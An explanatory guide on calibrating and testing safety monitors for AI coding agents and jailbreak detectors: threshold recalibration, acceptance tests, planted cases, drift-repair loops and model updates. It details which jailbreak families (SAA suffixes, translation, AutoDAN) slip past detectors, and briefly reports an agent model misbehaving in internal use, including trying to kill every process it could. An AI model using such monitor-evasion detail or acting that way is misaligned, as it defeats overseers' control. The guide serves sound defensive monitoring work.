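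Most review teams are better off with a fixed threshold that they recalibrate every week or month than with one that adjusts continuously. New task types and new models tend to arrive on a known date, so the team can recalibrate then instead of letting the threshold drift towards a new value. A fixed threshold can also have a certified false-positive rate, and it makes alarm counts comparable from week to week. The single thresholds that Schirmer and colleagues tested relied on the calibration cases coming from the same source as the live work, and regular recalibration keeps that condition roughly true.

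Recalibrating also takes only about 22 of the week's 770 reviews if reviewers check just the highest-scoring cases in a sample of 3,000. But a change in the task mix just after a recalibration could flood the queue for days, so a drift alarm should trigger the next recalibration early.

*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) adds that changing a threshold takes work, because someone has to reconfigure the detector. It looks for a balance between changing the threshold constantly and never changing it.

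Continuous adjustment makes more sense when the scores of harmless cases drift gradually or follow a daily cycle, and an overflowing queue does immediate damage. One example is a monitor that passes cases to a second automatic checker with fixed capacity, as in OpenAI's layered system. Even there, people should set upper and lower limits for the threshold at each scheduled recalibration, and the program should move it only within those limits.

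## Testing a recalibrated monitor and putting it into use

A new threshold can bring false alarms back to their target and still let most attacks of some kinds through. *Beyond AUROC* measured false alarms and attack detection for the jailbreak detector MTK. With a threshold set on Dolly prompts, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 across twelve attack families, but it raised far too many false alarms on real users' prompts. Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the false-positive rate to 5.4%, but it also lowered average detection to 57.0%.

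The average hides large differences between families. These are some of MTK's detection rates after recalibration to a 5% target:

| Attack family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a specially optimised suffix) | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Zulu (translates the request) | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN (evolves jailbreak templates) | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
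| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK ranks an SAA attack above a harmless prompt 92% of the time, yet it caught only 1 of 500 such attacks. This can happen when the attacks all get similar scores. Suppose every attack has the same score and 8% of harmless prompts score higher. The attacks then outrank 92% of harmless prompts, but a threshold that only 5% of harmless prompts exceed would miss them all.

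A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks the monitor detects. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, which is 11 more false alarms in 500 prompts. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone moves the false-positive rate by about 1.5 points, so two teams could follow the same procedure and get very different detection rates.

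### Four acceptance tests

Suppose the coding team has reserved 11 of its 110 daily reviews for random audits and guaranteed 30 to administration. It has chosen these thresholds:

| | Coding | Administration |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.30 | 3.21 |
| Expected false-positive rate | 1.08% | 0.74% |
| Expected alarms a day | 69 | 30 |
| Expected detection rate | 71% | 36% |

The detection rates come from the bell curves assumed earlier, and nobody has checked them on administration. Before relying on this plan, the team should test:

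- the false-positive rate of each task type, on work that played no part in setting the threshold
- the detection of planted bad cases, by task type and by kind of misbehaviour
- the length of the review queue
- how often reviewers agree about the same case

The team testing the monitor should write down the pass marks before seeing any results, because the people who built the monitor will want it to pass. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tested a program that checks an AI system's reports for made-up content, and set the conditions for going live before reading the data from the trial run.

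Testing against a strict false positive limit takes a large sample. To be 95% confident that the rate for administration is below 1%, the team can allow only 4 false alarms in 1,000 harmless tasks. A monitor with a true rate of 0.74% would fail that test 86% of the time. With 10,000 tasks, the team can allow 83 false alarms, and the same monitor would pass about 87% of the time. Administration generates that many tasks in two and a half days, and reviewers have to open only the 75 or so that raise an alarm.

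Planted cases are known bad tasks that the team runs through the monitor. If the team plants 50 in administration and the monitor catches 18, the measured rate is 36%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 23% to 51%. The overall rate can also hide a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor missed every time. If the 50 cases were ten each of five kinds, the monitor could have caught 45% of the cases from four kinds and none from the fifth. The true detection rate for the fifth kind could still be as high as 26%, so the team should plant more cases of that kind. If the monitor misses 29 in a row, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 10%.

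The queue test is partly arithmetic. The plan produces 99 alarms a day on average for 99 reviews, which sounds ideal but leaves no room to catch up after a busy day. If daily counts vary as they do for independent tasks, this is the average backlog at the end of a day:

| Average alarms a day | Average backlog with 99 reviews a day |
|---|---|
| 99 | about 75 after 100 days, and still growing |
| 98 | about 43 |
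| 95 | about 7 |
| 90 | about 1 |

Raising the coding threshold slightly to bring the average down to 95 would mean missing about one more bad case every 20 days, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. The team should also time the reviews. If an administration case takes 15 minutes and a coding case takes 10, the 30 administration reviews take as long as 45 coding reviews.

For agreement, two people review the same sample without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when bad cases are rare, since two reviewers who call everything harmless always agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

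kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people review 100 alarms. They both call 4 bad and 92 harmless, and each calls 2 bad that the other calls harmless. They agree on 96%, but they would agree on about 89% by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.65. The score understates the disagreement, because they agree on only half of the eight alarms that either of them called bad.

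*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports this measure for agreement between human labels and those of a language model applying a safety policy. On one dataset, the labels agreed in 92% of cases, with a kappa of 0.84. On another, they agreed in 93% of cases, but kappa was lower, at 0.77, because chance agreement was about 70%, compared with 50% on the first dataset.

### Why planted cases overstate detection

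People can plant only test cases they have thought of, and they often base them on the same past incidents they used to build the monitor. Wu's program caught all six test cases based on known failures and none of the four with new patterns. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable catch rate, but one would expect this difference from rules written in response to past failures.

Planted cases may also be plainer than real ones. *Beyond AUROC* tested MTK on 850 different harmful requests, with and without SAA suffixes. On Llama-2, MTK caught 93.5% of the plain requests and 11.2% of those with suffixes. On Llama-3, it caught 96.9% and 0.7%. A team that planted only plain requests would have approved a monitor that missed most SAA attacks.

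Near-duplicate test cases cause a related problem, because fifty planted cases that vary one trick give little evidence about whether the monitor would catch a different one. All 500 of the original SAA prompts, for example, contained the same underlying request and differed mainly in their suffixes, which is why the researchers built the larger set.

It is hard even to know whether a planted case of deception is genuine. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A model told to lie may be following instructions, and its activations could differ from those of a model that deceives for its own reasons. They consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

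Some failures never reach the monitor. Of 24 past incidents that Wu labelled, 16 left no evidence in the text that the program reads, for example because a process died silently. Wu recorded whether each incident had left evidence in that text. A coding team should do the same, and report the detection rate for incidents that left evidence its monitor could read as well as the rate for all known incidents.

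A low score on planted cases is good evidence that a monitor works poorly. Because a high score is only weak evidence that it works well, random audits have to continue after release.

### A maintenance loop tested on simulated drift

Sandoval and Topcu turned these steps into a repeatable procedure. They start with an existing safety classifier, which labels each exchange between a user and a model safe or unsafe. Two small probes, one for each verdict, read the classifier's activations and estimate whether the verdict breaks the operator's written policy. If a verdict is probably wrong, the system reverses it. The estimates also feed a drift detector, which starts the following loop:

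1. The drift detector raises an alarm.
2. The system records the mixture, meaning how much of the traffic is new material.
3. The operator labels 300 fresh cases drawn in the same proportions.
4. The system refits its probes with those labels.
5. It tests the refitted probes on 300 other labelled cases. Detection may be at most 5 percentage points lower than before the drift, and false positives at most 5 points higher.
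6. If the probes pass, they go into use and the drift detector gets a new baseline. If they fail, the operator labels another 300 cases, up to 1,200, and after that escalates to fine-tuning the classifier itself.

The repair sets a new threshold and also trains the probes on the new labels. The researchers ran 100 episodes with the classifier Llama Guard 3. In each, they mixed one of ten unfamiliar categories of harm into ordinary traffic at a steadily rising rate. The loop repaired the monitor within the budget in 79 episodes, 64 of them on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for the test.

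When the audit could grow until the data ran out, at 1,817 to 3,720 labels, 87 episodes passed, up from 79 within the budget. Of the 21 episodes that had failed within the budget, 11 now passed and 10 failed again. Three episodes that had passed before now failed, so 13 did not pass at any audit size in this run. More labels explain only part of the gain, because 5 of the 11 newly passing episodes needed no more labels than the budget allowed and passed on a different selection of cases.

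"Repaired" means only that the refitted probes stayed within the tolerances. On the same test cases, the refitted probes had better detection than the old ones in 44 of the 79 repairs, the same detection in 27 and worse detection in 8. The median gain was 1.4 points.

The test was also too small for its tolerances, since the measured detection rates had a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the 5 points allowed. In one episode, the loop used 3,720 labels without passing, and the researchers then fine-tuned the classifier. On a larger set of 2,820 cases, the original classifier with refitted probes also met the standard. The researchers attributed the earlier failure to the small size of the 300-case test, in which a single unsafe case moved the detection rate by about two points.

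A coding team could copy the order of the steps but not the numbers. Raising the false positive rate by five percentage points would add 200 alarms a day from administration tasks alone. A random sample of 300 coding tasks usually contains no bad cases, so the team would have to use planted cases for the detection half of the test.

The loop can also let a monitor get worse over a series of changes. The test result after each repair becomes the standard for the next repair, so the monitor could lose up to 5 points each time and still pass every test. The team should keep the original standard as well. In five runs with several changes in a row, the loop made between zero and four repairs before it stopped. Two of these runs ended when a new kind of harm raised no drift alarm, because the baseline already included so much harmful material (more than half in one run). Without an alarm there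 was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the change was harmless.

All the drift was simulated. The researchers chose the categories and the schedule, changed one thing at a time, and used a language model's labels as ground truth. They say drift in live use remains untested.

### Releasing the new thresholds

The safest first step is shadow mode, in which the new monitor scores live work but its verdicts have no effect. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran a jailbreak detector this way on production traffic for a month from December 2025. The detector flagged 0.05% of queries. Testing on real traffic is worthwhile because the flag rate can differ from the one expected when the threshold was set. An earlier version's threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but it flagged only 0.038% of production traffic.

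Shadow mode also exposes simple faults. Wu's program produced a systematic false positive on its first production run. Wu fixed it, and no others appeared in the 26-day trial that followed.

The coding team can run the old and new thresholds side by side and look at the cases where only one of them raises an alarm. In coding, the new threshold adds about 5 alarms a day. In administration, it drops about 210 a day, of which roughly 1 in 620 should be bad. If reviewers open 30 of the dropped alarms at random, they will probably find no bad cases. Finding two should stop the release, because the chance of that would be about 1 in 900 if the team's estimates were right. U.S. Bank's staff did the same kind of check when they sampled transactions just below their alert thresholds.

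The team can then release the thresholds one task type at a time, which makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. Coding can go first, because the change is small and the team knows the work. Administration can follow in stages while reviewers track the number of alarms and how long each one takes.

After the switch, someone should plant a known bad case to confirm that the new setting works. At one point during development, Wu's program was supposedly live but had no effect, and nothing reported the fault. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a useful safeguard in a gateway between a company's staff and several AI vendors. The gateway shows administrators separately which version of the rules they have saved and which version is in force, and it keeps the last good version if a new one fails to load.

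A lack of alarms in the first days of use doesn't prove that a monitor works. Wu's program raised no alarms in its first 12 live days, so Wu reported its precision as undefined. For administration, the team expects to find about one bad case every three days among its alarms. Under that estimate, the chance of finding none in 12 days is only about 1%. If that happens, either bad cases are rarer than the team thought or the monitor is missing more of them.

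The team also needs a way to reverse every release. For coding, it can restore the old threshold. Doing the same for administration would bring back 240 false alarms a day, so the team would also have to limit administration to about 500 tasks a day, which is as many as 30 daily reviews can cover at that threshold.

### What to record

A threshold is only as good as the conditions the team set it under, and people forget those within months. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* writes each policy change and its log entry in a single operation, so nobody can change a rule without leaving a record. For the coding system's administration threshold, the record might look like this:

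| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Whole administration tasks, with the versions of the coding agent and the monitor |
| Threshold and limit | 3.21, for at most 1% false positives |
| Calibration data | 10,000 tasks drawn at random from 1 to 14 September, with the highest scores reviewed |
| Test results | 71 false alarms in 10,000 later tasks; 18 of 50 planted cases caught |
| In force since | 28 September |
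| Way back | Old threshold, with at most 500 administration tasks a day |
| Triggers for review | More than 46 or fewer than 14 alarms in a day; a new tool or task type; a new agent or monitor version; three months since calibration |

The range of 14 to 46 alarms is three standard deviations on either side of the expected 30. The lower limit is meant to catch work that scores too low, like the web-console tasks.

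### When the monitored model changes

A new model needs the full set of tests even if users' requests stay the same. The monitor may score the new model's harmless work differently, as Xiao found when a more capable model copied emails more faithfully and set off far more false alarms. The model's bad behaviour may also change, so the old planted cases may no longer resemble it.

Activation probes can also fail after a model update because they use the model's internal activations, which the update can change. The probe in Anthropic's system, for example, uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it monitors. An updated model may still represent the difference between safe and unsafe requests, but in a form that the old probe can't detect.

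How much an update damages a monitor depends on the kind of update, and an update intended to make a model safer can break its monitor. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested probes on two models under 12 kinds of update. Fine-tuning a model on when to refuse requests damaged ordinary probes much more than quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern.

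*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* tries to avoid the problem by describing each case by its distance from a fixed set of examples. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the best version of this method lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points on average across the updates. The simplest precaution for other probes is to retest them after every update. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* suggests trying repairs in order of effort, from realigning the activations without labels to retraining the probe with labels.

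OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured the failures that staff saw during limited internal use of its long-running model. The company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures and added the monitor that reviews whole trajectories. To test the monitor, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and that it judged all the misses low-severity. It then restored limited access and kept adjusting the monitor to interrupt users less.

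The order of these steps is sensible, but the evidence for the monitor is limited. OpenAI gives no detection or false-positive rates, and the test used the kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards. The model also behaves somewhat differently on each replay, so a clean run might mean only that it didn't try the same thing again. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which did no damage because it timed out.

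A team replacing its model should start the new one on a small share of tasks, with more random audits than usual. The team needs a new calibration set drawn from the new model's harmless work, as well as new planted cases made with that model. It shouldn't use the old detection rate in any calculation until it has measured the rate again.

### When no threshold is good enough

Changing the threshold moves the cutoff without changing how the monitor ranks cases. If bad cases sit just below the cutoff, the team can lower it and pay for more reviews, as in the example of SAA attacks on Llama-2. If the monitor ranks bad cases among harmless ones, lowering the threshold mostly adds false alarms. The detector HiddenDetect ranked SAA attacks on Llama-3 above harmless prompts only 9% of the time, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the attacks would also flag most harmless prompts.

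The coding team can find out which situation it is in by choosing the lowest detection rate it would accept and calculating the alarms. For a 70% detection rate in administration, the answer depends on how high bad tasks score:

| Average score of bad administration tasks | Alarms a day needed to catch 70% |
|---|---|
| 2.85, as assumed so far | about 240 |
| 1.85 | about 1,160 |
| 0.77, the same as harmless tasks | about 2,800 |

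Hiring more reviewers could be reasonable for 240 alarms, but at 1,160 the team needs a better monitor. A strict limit on false positives makes it more likely that the team will need one. When *Beyond AUROC* lowered the limit from 5% to 1%, no detector that uses a model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

Retraining a monitor to catch one kind of attack can make it worse at catching others. In *Beyond AUROC*, the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with ones shaped like SAA attacks and reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection fell for both SAA (from 43.8% to 32.4%) and the other families (from 47.2% to 9.5%). A retrained monitor therefore has to pass every acceptance test again, including those for misbehaviour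 that the old one caught easily.

Adding another monitor may be safer than changing the existing one. Windowed perplexity, which flags unusual text, caught every SAA attack on three of the four models even with false alarms limited to 1%, and SAA is one of the attacks MTK detects worst. It would be a poor replacement for MTK, because with a 5% limit it caught an average of only 21% to 25% of attacks on those three models, compared with 57% to 74% for MTK. The two monitors would have to share the limit on false alarms.

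Until a better monitor passes its tests, the team has to restrict the work, for example by giving agents read-only access or holding risky actions for approval. The team can also change the agent. OpenAI found its models tended to forget instructions during long runs, and training the model to remember them kept it within them for longer.

Sometimes the records lack enough detail. If a web console logs only that an agent "updated settings", retraining won't help the monitor tell a routine change from a harmful one. The team should then get the console to log the actual changes, and keep agents from changing settings there until it does.
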